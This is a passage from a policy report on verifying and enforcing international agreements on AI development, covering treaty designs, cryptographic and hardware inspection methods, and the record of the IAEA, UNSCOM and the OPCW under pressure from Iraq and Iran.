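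In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with punishments that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, partly because it expected most other members to side with the United States. China or the United States would have the same worry today about any body in which its rival had more support.

When states keep control of penalties, they don't apply them consistently. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that major powers have a reason to overlook violations by friendly states. A host with a fixed scale of penalties could, at least in theory, treat friends and enemies alike.

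Trager and colleagues propose a clever way to get some of this consistency without giving the host any power to punish. Each participating country would pass a law against importing goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The International AI Organization could refuse to certify any country that lacked such laws. Governments normally have to act together to impose a penalty, and each hopes that the others will bear the cost. Under these laws, the penalty would apply automatically unless governments acted together to prevent it. A government could still repeal its law, but it would have to do so openly.

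### Sharing benefits

The United States and China don't need a host to share the benefits of AI with them, but other countries may want something in return for accepting limits on chips. A host could provide access under fixed rules, so that these countries' access wouldn't depend on staying on good terms with one of the rivals. The rivals would lose a favour they can now use to win allies. They might accept this for ordinary services, but probably not for the best models. Ho and colleagues warned that their Frontier AI Collaborative might spread dangerous technology and still struggle to help the people who most needed it.

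Stafford and Trager argue that when a race has a clear leader, the leader can share technology with countries far behind in return for their staying out. The bargain appeals to those countries because they have little hope of winning. It might work for most of the world, but it is much less likely to satisfy China, whose labs are only months behind. Scher and colleagues rely on a simpler incentive by allowing only members of their treaty to own large clusters of AI chips.

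### Building AI together

The mildest kind of joint development is shared safety research, like Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project. It could give researchers from several countries access to powerful models and enough compute to study them. It might also draw safety researchers away from the labs that most need them, and every additional person with access could leak a model. The rivals could reasonably start with subjects that reveal little, such as how to write a good test.

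The other extreme is an international monopoly, in which one organisation builds the most advanced AI and everybody else stops. Miotti's proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium, for example, would run the world's only advanced AI facility and share its breakthroughs once it had shown they were safe. A global ban would stop anyone else from training AI with more than a certain amount of compute.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments should reconsider the idea, partly because its monitoring would be less invasive. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan for controlling atomic energy, made a similar argument in 1946. If only the international body may do dangerous work, any national site for it is a breach, so inspectors don't have to read the site's logs to find out exactly what it is doing, as they would if states could do such work up to a limit. The argument is weaker for AI than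 for uranium, because the chips that serve ordinary customers can also train models, and inspectors would still have to tell the two uses apart.

States would also have a strong incentive to capture a monopoly, because whoever controlled the organisation would control what might be the most powerful technology in the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that powerful states fear their rivals will capture such bodies. Of the eleven functions, rivals are least likely to hand over this one, because a government that expects to win the race would be giving up its victory, and even one that expects to lose would worry about who runs the organisation.

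### How the proposals divide the work

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the monopoly with two lesser transfers of power. Under state-enforced caps, each state polices its own developers and may retaliate against states that don't. A third party may monitor compliance, but it can't stop anyone. Under international verification, an international body has some control itself, for instance because large training runs need its permission. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible. In their view, the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent is a non-proliferation agreement, in which the leading powers stop a technology from spreading to others. Such an agreement might reduce the number of competitors, but it would leave the United States and China free to race each other.

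The draft treaty falls between state-enforced caps and international verification. Its technical body can order a pause in a training run, but the United States and China can each overrule it. The International AI Organization is closer to state-enforced caps, since it mostly checks whether countries are monitoring their own companies.

| Function | International AI Organization | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
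| Setting limits | Internationally agreed minimum standards | Caps in the treaty, which the technical body can change unless the US or China vetoes |
| Registering chips | Optional | Compulsory |
| Inspecting companies | National regulators, or the organisation itself where a country asks it to | American, Chinese and other inspectors, whom the technical body coordinates |
| Judging compliance | The organisation certifies countries | The US and China, by consensus |
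| Imposing penalties | Other countries, through their trade laws | Member states, with military action as a last resort |
| Military AI | Exempt | Included, with less access to sensitive sites |

Trager and colleagues would let an international body judge states but mostly keep it out of companies, which protects the labs' secrets. Scher and colleagues would let foreign inspectors deep into data centres but leave the judgement to the two most powerful governments. Each group would hand over a function that the other considers too sensitive, which suggests that nobody yet knows whether rivals would mind more about losing secrecy or losing control over the judgement.

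### An unregistered data centre

Suppose a technician discovers 3,000 unregistered H100 chips in the warehouse where she works. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000, so this one could easily have escaped notice. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations. Working together just as efficiently, 3,000 would take about four days.

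Under the draft treaty, the technician can report the site anonymously to the technical body, and members must protect her from retaliation. The technical body passes the information to the United States and China. If the warehouse is in a member state that isn't on the Executive Council, any other member can ask that state's government for an explanation, which is due within five days, or request a challenge inspection straight away. The United States and China must both approve the inspection. The government then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

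Both the accused government and its accuser must approve the inspectors, who report to the Council. The Council decides whether there was a violation, and it can demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions, which the members then carry out. This process is very fast by diplomatic standards, but if the accuser waits for an explanation, the owner could finish the forbidden run and copy the model elsewhere before the explanation is due.

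If the warehouse were in Nevada instead and China asked for an inspection, the United States could veto it, because the draft makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion. The United States could also block a finding that it broke the treaty. China would then have only the technician's story and its own intelligence. It could impose sanctions by itself or invoke a clause that lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence when milder methods fail. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

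The treaty would therefore work much better against other countries than between the two rivals. Scher and colleagues defend the Council's structure as reflecting where power lies, and neither government would readily give up its veto. Both might accept a narrower exception. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the executive council votes to stop it. The AI treaty could similarly allow a few inspections a year that the accused country can't veto, while keeping the veto for everything else.

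Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, the technician would go to her country's own AI regulator, assuming the shared standards require owners to register such sites. The regulator inspects the warehouse, decides whether the company broke the law and punishes it, so no foreign inspector has to enter. The International AI Organization judges whether the country's system of regulation worked. The country can keep its certificate if the regulator acted promptly, even though one of its companies cheated. If the regulator ignored the technician, the organisation can withhold the certificate, and other countries' trade laws then take effect.

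If this warehouse is in Nevada, the last step of the plan is the difficult one, because countries that depend on American AI would have to block a huge range of goods, which might hurt them as much as it hurt the United States. If the warehouse belongs to the US Army, the plan doesn't apply. The plan is also better suited to a careless government than to a dishonest one, because a government that secretly wants the training run to succeed can have its regulator inspect the warehouse and report that everything is in order.

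### What a finding can do by itself

In both versions of the story, the host can't fine the owner, seize the chips or stop the training run. A critic might therefore call the host useless, since a government that wants to cheat can ignore the opinion of a powerless body.

The usual reply is that other people do have power, and a finding they trust may persuade them to use it. Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. An impartial report would give the Dutch government a better reason to stop exports of those machines than an American accusation would. Legislators and voters in the offending country might also take such a report more seriously than a foreign rival's complaint.

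This reply is convincing for a medium-sized country that buys its chips abroad, but it fails in several situations:

- **The offender doesn't need what others can withhold.** American companies design most AI chips, and China is developing its own supply chain.
- **Those who could act prefer not to.** They may depend on the offender for trade or protection.
- **The finding comes too late.** No embargo can undo a four-day training run if the owner has already copied the model.
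- **The offender accepts the price.** North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on with its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Several of these could apply at once to the United States or China. If either country cheats, the most important threat is that the other will resume training. A trusted finding can still help the country that resumes training show its allies that it didn't break the agreement first. But this threat deters cheating only if the honest side still has time to catch up.

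Engineers may eventually be able to give the host some power to enforce the agreement itself. The draft treaty mentions chips that the Council could switch off remotely if it couldn't verify how their owner was using them. Scher and colleagues also describe chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. They expect reliable versions of such controls to take two to five years to develop. A host that held a key to these controls could stop an offender without waiting for anyone else to act. However, hackers might steal the key, and no government will want foreigners to be able to turn off the computers that run its hospitals and banks. Governments would have less to fear from a control that blocked only large training runs, but it isn't certain that engineers could build one.

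## How an outside body could inspect AI without exposing secrets

An inspector who checks an AI agreement may have to find out where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether a model passed an agreed test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, organise their survey of methods around much the same three questions. The obvious way to answer any of them is to go and look, but that exposes things the inspected party has good reason to protect:

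| Question | What an inspector might ask to see | What the inspected party wants to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Every data centre, with a list of its hardware | The location of military computers |
| What are the chips doing? | The code and data for each job | Algorithms, customers' data and military uses |
| Did the model pass the test? | The model itself | Its weights, the internal numbers that a thief could copy and run |

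A country can recover from a leaked floor plan, but anyone who obtains leaked weights has the finished model. In the earlier worked example, restraint lasted only if inspectors caught enough cheating while exposing few secrets. One way to do both is to have software examine the secrets where no person can read them.

### Checking a training run that nobody sees

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside body could inspect AI without exposing secrets. Hardware inside each data centre would keep a tamper-proof record of what happens there, and those records would be tested in a separate, neutral data centre that both rivals have checked.

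The record relies on a standard cryptographic tool called a hash, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. A lab can therefore hand over the hash of its training data today without showing anyone the data. If the lab reveals the data next month, anybody can hash it again and confirm that it hasn't changed.

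Suppose an agreement caps training compute and bans training on instructions for making pathogens. An American lab wants to show China that its new model complies:

1. American and Chinese engineers check the lab's building, machines and cables against an agreed plan. Cameras and other sensors then watch for changes to the hardware.
2. The lab trains its model. As it does so, the verification hardware hashes the code, the data and the results, and sends China only the hashes.
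3. The lab sends an encrypted copy of its records to the neutral data centre, and China sends its tests. Both governments read the testing software in advance, but China can keep the test questions secret so that the lab can't prepare for them.
4. The neutral centre's computers decrypt the records and hash them again. If the hashes match the ones China already has, the records are genuine, and the computers run the tests on them.
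5. Both governments receive the result, which might be "under the cap, no banned data". The centre then deletes the records in a way that both can verify.

The centre takes in the lab's records and China's tests and releases only the result. This keeps the model hidden from China and the test questions hidden from the lab.

The lab might not have to send everything. Suppose it divides the record of a run into 10,000 pieces and hashes each one, and the centre then picks 150 at random to check. If the lab has falsified 2% of the pieces, the centre has a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. If the lab has falsified only one piece, the chance is 1.5%. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing a compute cap, which a cheat would have to break thousands of times, than a ban on one dangerous file.

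A stricter version would stop the lab from using its model until the check was over. The hardware would lock the finished model with an American key and a Chinese one, and China would release its key once the model had passed. This would address Daley's worry that inspectors may discover a forbidden model only after its developer has copied it. But it would also let China delay a lawful American model by raising more questions. Harack and colleagues mention a variant in which neutral parties hold keys too. If the host held the outside key instead of China, with fixed rules for releasing it, China could not delay the model this way.

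The scheme can enforce only rules that software can check on digital files. By itself, it can't verify work in which an AI uses outside tools such as the internet, because the tools can carry information in and out. This is a serious gap because AI agents now do much of their work online.

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. This is an informed estimate, though they have designed the system only in outline. It is also a reason to start early, as engineers did when they began developing the equipment used to verify the 1987 INF Treaty years before anybody signed it.

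### Equipment that a rival can check

Chinese officials have to believe that the hardware in the American lab hashes everything, and American officials that it sends only the hashes to Beijing. Whether both can be satisfied depends on where the hardware is placed.

The quickest option is to use the AI chips themselves. Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which runs a job in a sealed area that even the chip's owner can't read and produces a signed statement of which code ran. But China would have to trust a chip that an American company designed. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can check them all without destroying the chip. Even if inspectors took one chip apart, they couldn't prove that the others were identical. Nvidia also did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical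 attacks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further weaknesses. If somebody breaks the cryptography built into a chip, the owner has to replace the chip. Attackers may also learn secrets from the chip's power use and timing. The paper also cites Heim and colleagues' judgement that detailed checks of this kind are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although the technology is getting closer.

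The alternative is to put the verification hardware on the network cables, where it hashes the data passing through them. A device that does only this can use older, simpler chips, which engineers can examine directly or the two sides can manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design and install, whereas a new feature on AI chips would take years to spread. But simple chips are slow, and the chips in an AI data centre exchange enormous amounts of data, so the devices would probably monitor traffic between large groups of chips, or at the edge of the building, rather than between every pair.

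Each side could also bring its own device. The two independently built devices would hash the same traffic, and a mismatch would set off an alarm. Only the lab's device would keep a readable copy. Harack and colleagues suggest that a credible third party could supply another device. When only two devices disagree, nobody can tell which is at fault, but if one of three differs from the others, it is probably the one at fault.

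*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It puts a tap on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, and the two sides jointly generate any random numbers the design needs through a digital coin toss. An auditor can later demand the data behind any recorded hash (a digital fingerprint of the data) and have a privacy-preserving facility check them. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre. However, the design has not been tested in a field trial, and it covers only the tapped cables. Inspectors would still have to make sure the building had no other way to communicate.

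The neutral data centre is probably the hardest part to secure, because it would briefly hold both sides' secrets. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Cutting the centre off from all outside networks would help, but would also make it harder for the two governments to monitor it remotely. If nobody can secure such a centre, much of the scheme fails.

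### What a host adds once the rivals have checked the machines

A host may still be useful after both governments have inspected every device, because people would have a lot left to do even if the devices worked perfectly. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should run their scheme, but they observe that institutions are most valuable when three or more states have a complicated arrangement to manage.

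If the neutral centre stood in Virginia, the United States would control who and what could reach it, and could seize it in a crisis. Harack and colleagues prefer to use one or more neutral countries, so that no single government could threaten to shut the system down. They expect each rival might want the right to wipe the centre's memory without asking the other. A host could look after the building, hold the keys and the visitors' log, and make sure nothing entered or left unless both rivals agreed.

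Repairs would take up more time than diplomats might expect, because AI chips often break. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, if one in twenty fails each year, technicians will open the machines nearly ten times a week. The owner could tamper with a machine during any repair, and the rival could accuse it of doing so. Harack and colleagues propose that the rival's inspector watch repairs, and they call for research into how much this would slow the work. A resident team from the host organisation could attend every repair in both countries, so the rivals would need fewer of their own people in each other's data centres.

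The same team could investigate anomalies. Suppose a chip stops responding to the signals that confirm nobody has altered it. The chip may have failed, but a nervous rival will suspect tampering. A host could follow the same procedure in both countries, checking the other sensors first and visiting the site if they didn't explain why the chip stopped responding.

When the software in the neutral centre gives an unclear result, a person will have to look at the records. Harack and colleagues propose assessors who would read selected records inside the centre and report only whether the party complied. Microsoft and Huawei set some precedent for letting outsiders study secrets in a controlled place when they allowed governments to examine their source code under tight restrictions. But an assessor would remember what she read, so she might have to accept a ban on working for any government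 or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case she might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

A yes-or-no answer protects secrets but makes the assessor less accountable, because nobody outside can check the assessor's reasons. The host could reduce this problem by giving the same records to three assessors, one acceptable to each of the two rivals and a third from elsewhere, and having them reach their answers separately.

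Finally, other countries will want more than the rivals' word for the result, and they would have more reason to trust it if the host's staff had been present since construction. If one rival later claimed that the other had rigged the equipment, the host could show who had opened which cabinet and when. In an agreement between two countries that don't need outside help, a joint commission could do most of this work.

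### Simpler methods that are ready sooner

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that inspectors who are allowed into a data centre can often do without advanced technology. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for methods in nuclear inspection. She reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses and discusses three in detail, which appear in the first rows of this table:

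| Method | Readiness | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public database of news, research and shipping records | High, needs nobody's consent | Never complete | Krawec |
| Voluntary reports by labs | Medium | Labs choose what to report | Krawec |
| Confidential hardware list for each data centre | Low | No central body can demand the lists | Krawec |
| Chip counts and security cameras | Usable now | Inspectors need to get in | Scher and Thiergart |
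| Chips that prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers | Needs better chip security | A stolen key would allow false answers | Scher and Thiergart |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Needs physical access and monitoring | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Under two years to design and test one version | Must resist tampering by a state | Scher and Thiergart |
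| Re-running declared jobs | Needs years of work | Needs computers that both sides trust | Scher and Thiergart |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact and reveal nothing else | Impractical at scale | Enormous computing cost | Harack and colleagues |

Krawec gives hardware lists a low rating because no organisation has the power to demand them, but an agreement that created a host could supply that power. Compiling the lists is ordinary bookkeeping. A nuclear plant reports the type, quantity and location of all its nuclear material to the IAEA, which compares the report with its inspectors' measurements. A data centre could report its chips, servers and networking equipment to the host in the same way, and the host would keep the list confidential.

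A physical count should also reveal few of a lab's secrets. Harack and colleagues think that an inspector who used only her own senses in a data centre would learn the layout of the building, the equipment and how it was connected, which is what she came to check. Managed access, in which agreed limits on an inspection protect unrelated secrets, could reduce the risk further. Nuclear inspectors have accepted covers, as under New START, and have measured some objects only from the outside. An AI agreement would need equivalents, which might include covered screens and a fixed route through the building. Governments could also avoid putting AI data centres next to secret military equipment.

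Millions of AI chips are already in use, so inspectors can't keep examining them all. They could check every chip once, attach seals that show tampering, and return to inspect a random sample. Most seals reveal only whether someone has broken them. They can also be cheap. One proposal is to identify chips by sticking glitter on them and photographing the pattern.

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and say these methods can test a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical, because a government with a lot at stake can employ only loyal staff and keep witnesses away from inspectors. How much inspectors learn probably depends on the country, since people in a more closed system may be afraid to talk. A host that relied heavily on interviews would therefore hold the more open country to a stricter standard. It should treat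 an interview as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a kind of accounting in which a data centre's owner declares all its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the owner shows that the unverified remainder is too small to hide a breach. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips, and inspectors verify 97% of their working hours. The other 3% comes to 7,200 chip-hours a day. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips would take two years to reach the cap in their draft treaty, which is about 280,000 chip-hours. The unverified remainder would add up to that in 39 days, or in more than ten years if the cap were a hundred times higher. A low cap may be safer, but it requires much more thorough inspection.

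Inspectors might verify some of those hours by measuring electricity. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reveal what a chip was doing if a state was trying to disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the idea using measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 draws during training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the researchers hid training inside a declared job of serving users. That is the right case to test, but a chip fitted with laboratory sensors is much easier to study than a working data centre. Very detailed power readings can also leak the data a chip is processing, so a host would have to keep them secret too.

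Limiting data flow means inspectors don't have to identify each job. They might let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow only a little data in and out of the group, enough to answer users' questions in text but too little for the group to join efficiently in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes similar limits and the re-running of declared jobs. Where no method gives enough assurance, it requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Switching them off is expensive for the owner, but it works with today's technology.

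Several weak checks can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch 40% of breaches will together catch 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If the same trick defeats all three, they are no better than one. The IAEA compares what states declare, what its inspectors find and what it learns from other sources, and Krawec recommends the same for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise proposes six layers of verification, some on the chips, others elsewhere in the hardware or dependent on people.

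### What a host cannot yet promise

All these methods work best at declared sites. Visiting one data centre can't prove that there isn't another, undeclared one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to look for undeclared sites without the suspect's permission, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. These are most likely to find large sites. A good chip register also helps, because a secret site can't be using chips that inspectors have accounted for.

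Research on algorithms is much harder to verify. A government can show inspectors what one team is working on, but it can hardly prove that no other team is working on something forbidden. To enforce a ban, a host would have to keep track of researchers as well as machines, which Harack and colleagues think is probably infeasible. The inspected party would also resist, because its algorithms are among the secrets it most wants to keep. This is a serious problem for a compute cap, which limits AI progress less as algorithms improve.

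AI on mobile military devices, such as drones, may take even longer to become inspectable, because an army won't let a rival track its weapons or study how they choose targets. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for such weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today, and only to a "limited" degree after five years of serious work.

Harack and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about military data centres. Engineers from both sides could check a small data centre built into a shipping container, and the army could then take it to a secret location while sensors reported whether anyone had opened it. The owner would have to bring it back for repairs, and the sensor data must not reveal its location. They call the idea highly speculative.

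Tests of a model's abilities have a different weakness, which is that the test itself may be poor even if confidential computing shows that the lab submitted the right model. Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing models is still at an early stage. A host can truthfully report that a model passed a particular test, but it can't conclude from this that the model is safe.

The host should therefore certify only what it has checked. In its first year, it might certify that inspectors had found the declared chips at the declared sites, with their seals intact. Once the computing checks worked, it could add that those sites had carried out no training run above the cap, and say how confident it was. It should never certify that a country has stopped racing, because the discovery of one secret laboratory would prove it wrong and make people doubt its other findings. The parties can still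 promise each other to ban certain research or limit AI in weapons, but they should list those promises separately and state that the host does not verify them.

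## How existing inspection bodies have held up under pressure

The argument for a third party assumes that rivals can build one and keep it honest. Three organisations have tried similar work. The IAEA checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors a worldwide ban. Each had to find out what a government was hiding, then persuade other governments to believe it and act. On the whole they have been better at finding the truth than at getting governments to act on it, though they have made some serious mistakes.

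### The programme the IAEA missed

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre near Baghdad and reported nothing wrong. They were checking the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile thousands of Iraqis were working towards a bomb, some of them in other buildings on the same site.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. According to an IAEA account of the first inspections, they knew little about Iraq's hidden nuclear work, and only from sanitised intelligence that foreign governments gave them. In June inspectors photographed trucks driving off with enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In September another team found documents on bomb design and refused to hand them back, so guards kept the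 team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

Some of the cheating had happened in places the inspectors did visit. According to an IAEA record, Australia's delegate complained to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium in safeguarded facilities. A later IAEA document describes Iraq's crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel by April 1991. Allied air raids stopped the programme that January. The inspectors would easily have noticed that the fuel was missing, but perhaps too late.

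The IAEA's mistake came more from habit than from law. When governments negotiated the model for its inspection agreements, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material that a state reported. But for 20 years the agency checked declared sites one at a time and didn't look for others. Between 1991 and 1993 the Board confirmed that inspectors must check that declarations are complete as well as correct. The agency began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it.

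North Korea was an early test of the International Atomic Energy Agency's new approach. The country's first declaration did not match what inspectors found, and in February 1993 the agency's Board demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the Board reported it to the Security Council. This time the agency caught the cheating early, but North Korea still built a bomb and tested it in 2006.

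### How UNSCOM lost its standing

UNSCOM dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It supervised the destruction of large chemical stocks, and in 1995 it got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme after four years of denials. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 and had not rebuilt them. UNSCOM had therefore largely succeeded, although it couldn't know this at the time.

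Because Iraq kept moving documents and equipment out of the inspectors' way, UNSCOM decided to study how the concealment worked. It had little intelligence capacity of its own, and governments lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries. From 1996 its inspectors secretly recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, and they relied on the United States and other governments to decode and translate the recordings. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help locate him as well as hidden missiles.

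In early 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used it to spy on the Iraqi military without telling the commission. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States had also tried to use the inspections to learn Saddam's movements.

By the time these stories appeared, UNSCOM had left Iraq. Its second chairman, Richard Butler, reported in December 1998 that Iraq was not cooperating. His inspectors withdrew, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security forces whose radios UNSCOM had been recording. Iraq never let the commission back in. Iraqi officials had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and diplomats who had dismissed this as propaganda now had to admit it was partly true.

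In December 1999 the Security Council voted 11 to 0 to replace UNSCOM, with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining. The new commission, UNMOVIC, hired its own staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

Iraq would probably have obstructed any inspectors, since it had done so from the start. But spying by some inspectors gave other governments a good reason to stop supporting the inspectors. It also harmed the majority who were not spies, because outsiders could not tell which ones were.

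### Right about Iraq in 2003

Inspectors from the IAEA and UNMOVIC returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, while the United States was preparing to invade. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that he had found no plausible sign, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme (United Nations, 2003). American officials thought Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but his experts concluded that it wanted them for rockets. He also said that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were "not authentic".

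ElBaradei reported that he had found no sign of weapons work. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, replied that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme. He also objected to putting the burden of proof on the inspectors and wanted Iraq to prove that there was no weapons work. Nobody had agreed in advance which standard would count as compliance. Blix, who dealt with chemical and biological weapons, was less definite than ElBaradei and asked for several more months.

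Powell's point about 1991 matters because an inspector who has missed one programme may miss another. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has a secret programme, and that inspectors would miss a real one half the time. If they find nothing, the official should lower the chance to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), or about 67%. If they would miss only one programme in ten, the chance falls to about 29%. The earlier miss therefore made the IAEA's clean report less convincing 12 years later. But Powell left out that the inspectors had since gained wider powers, better equipment and years of experience in Iraq, which made them much less likely to miss something.

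Days before the invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong about the country. The IAEA had not changed its conclusion when its inspectors left on 17 March, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. The invasion turned up no revived nuclear programme, and that September Cheney acknowledged he had been wrong to claim there was one (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Later, on Meet the Press, he defended his claims about Iran by citing the access of an international body that he thought most people wouldn't question. When the interviewer reminded him that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, Cheney said he would have to look at it again.

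The findings were trusted enough to give other governments a reason to withhold their support, but couldn't stop the United States from invading without it. France, Germany, Russia and China all cited the inspectors' progress when they argued against war, and the United States never obtained the resolution it wanted to authorise the invasion.

### Iran and the deal that inspectors said was working

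In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites that the IAEA had not found. Inspectors investigated, and in February 2006 the agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council then demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran did not comply with most of the Council's requirements, but it accepted restrictions under a deal with six powers in July 2015.

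The deal limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% a bomb needs, and gave inspectors extensive access in return for relief from sanctions. Brundage explains that it was meant to keep Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to build a weapon after deciding to do so, at around a year. A long breakout time gives other governments time to negotiate.

IAEA reports repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in May 2018 anyway. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the administration complained that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and ignored the country's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Some critics also doubted that inspectors could find secret nuclear work. Iran kept to the limits at first, but began to exceed them in 2019 as American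 sanctions tightened. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

The IAEA also faced pressure from critics who thought it was too soft. After Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018, FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that had opposed the deal, wanted the United States to demand a tougher investigation and the Board to supervise the agency more closely. Inspectors found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared and spent years asking for an explanation. The Board eventually requested a full assessment. The resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s (Iran International, *IAEA says Iran ran undeclared nuclear program using unreported material*, 2025).

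On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

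In Cairo in September 2025, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the IAEA's Board demanded that Iran account for its uranium without delay, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day, according to an IAEA report printed in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. That September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

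| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in breach | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demanded an account of its uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The vote count for November 2025 comes from Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هسته‌ایش گزارش دهد»*, and the one for September 2026 from The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The most important change, which the totals don't show, is that Russia and China supported the referral in 2006 but voted against all three later resolutions. Either can veto new sanctions in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the latest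 referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

### Is the IAEA biased against Iran?

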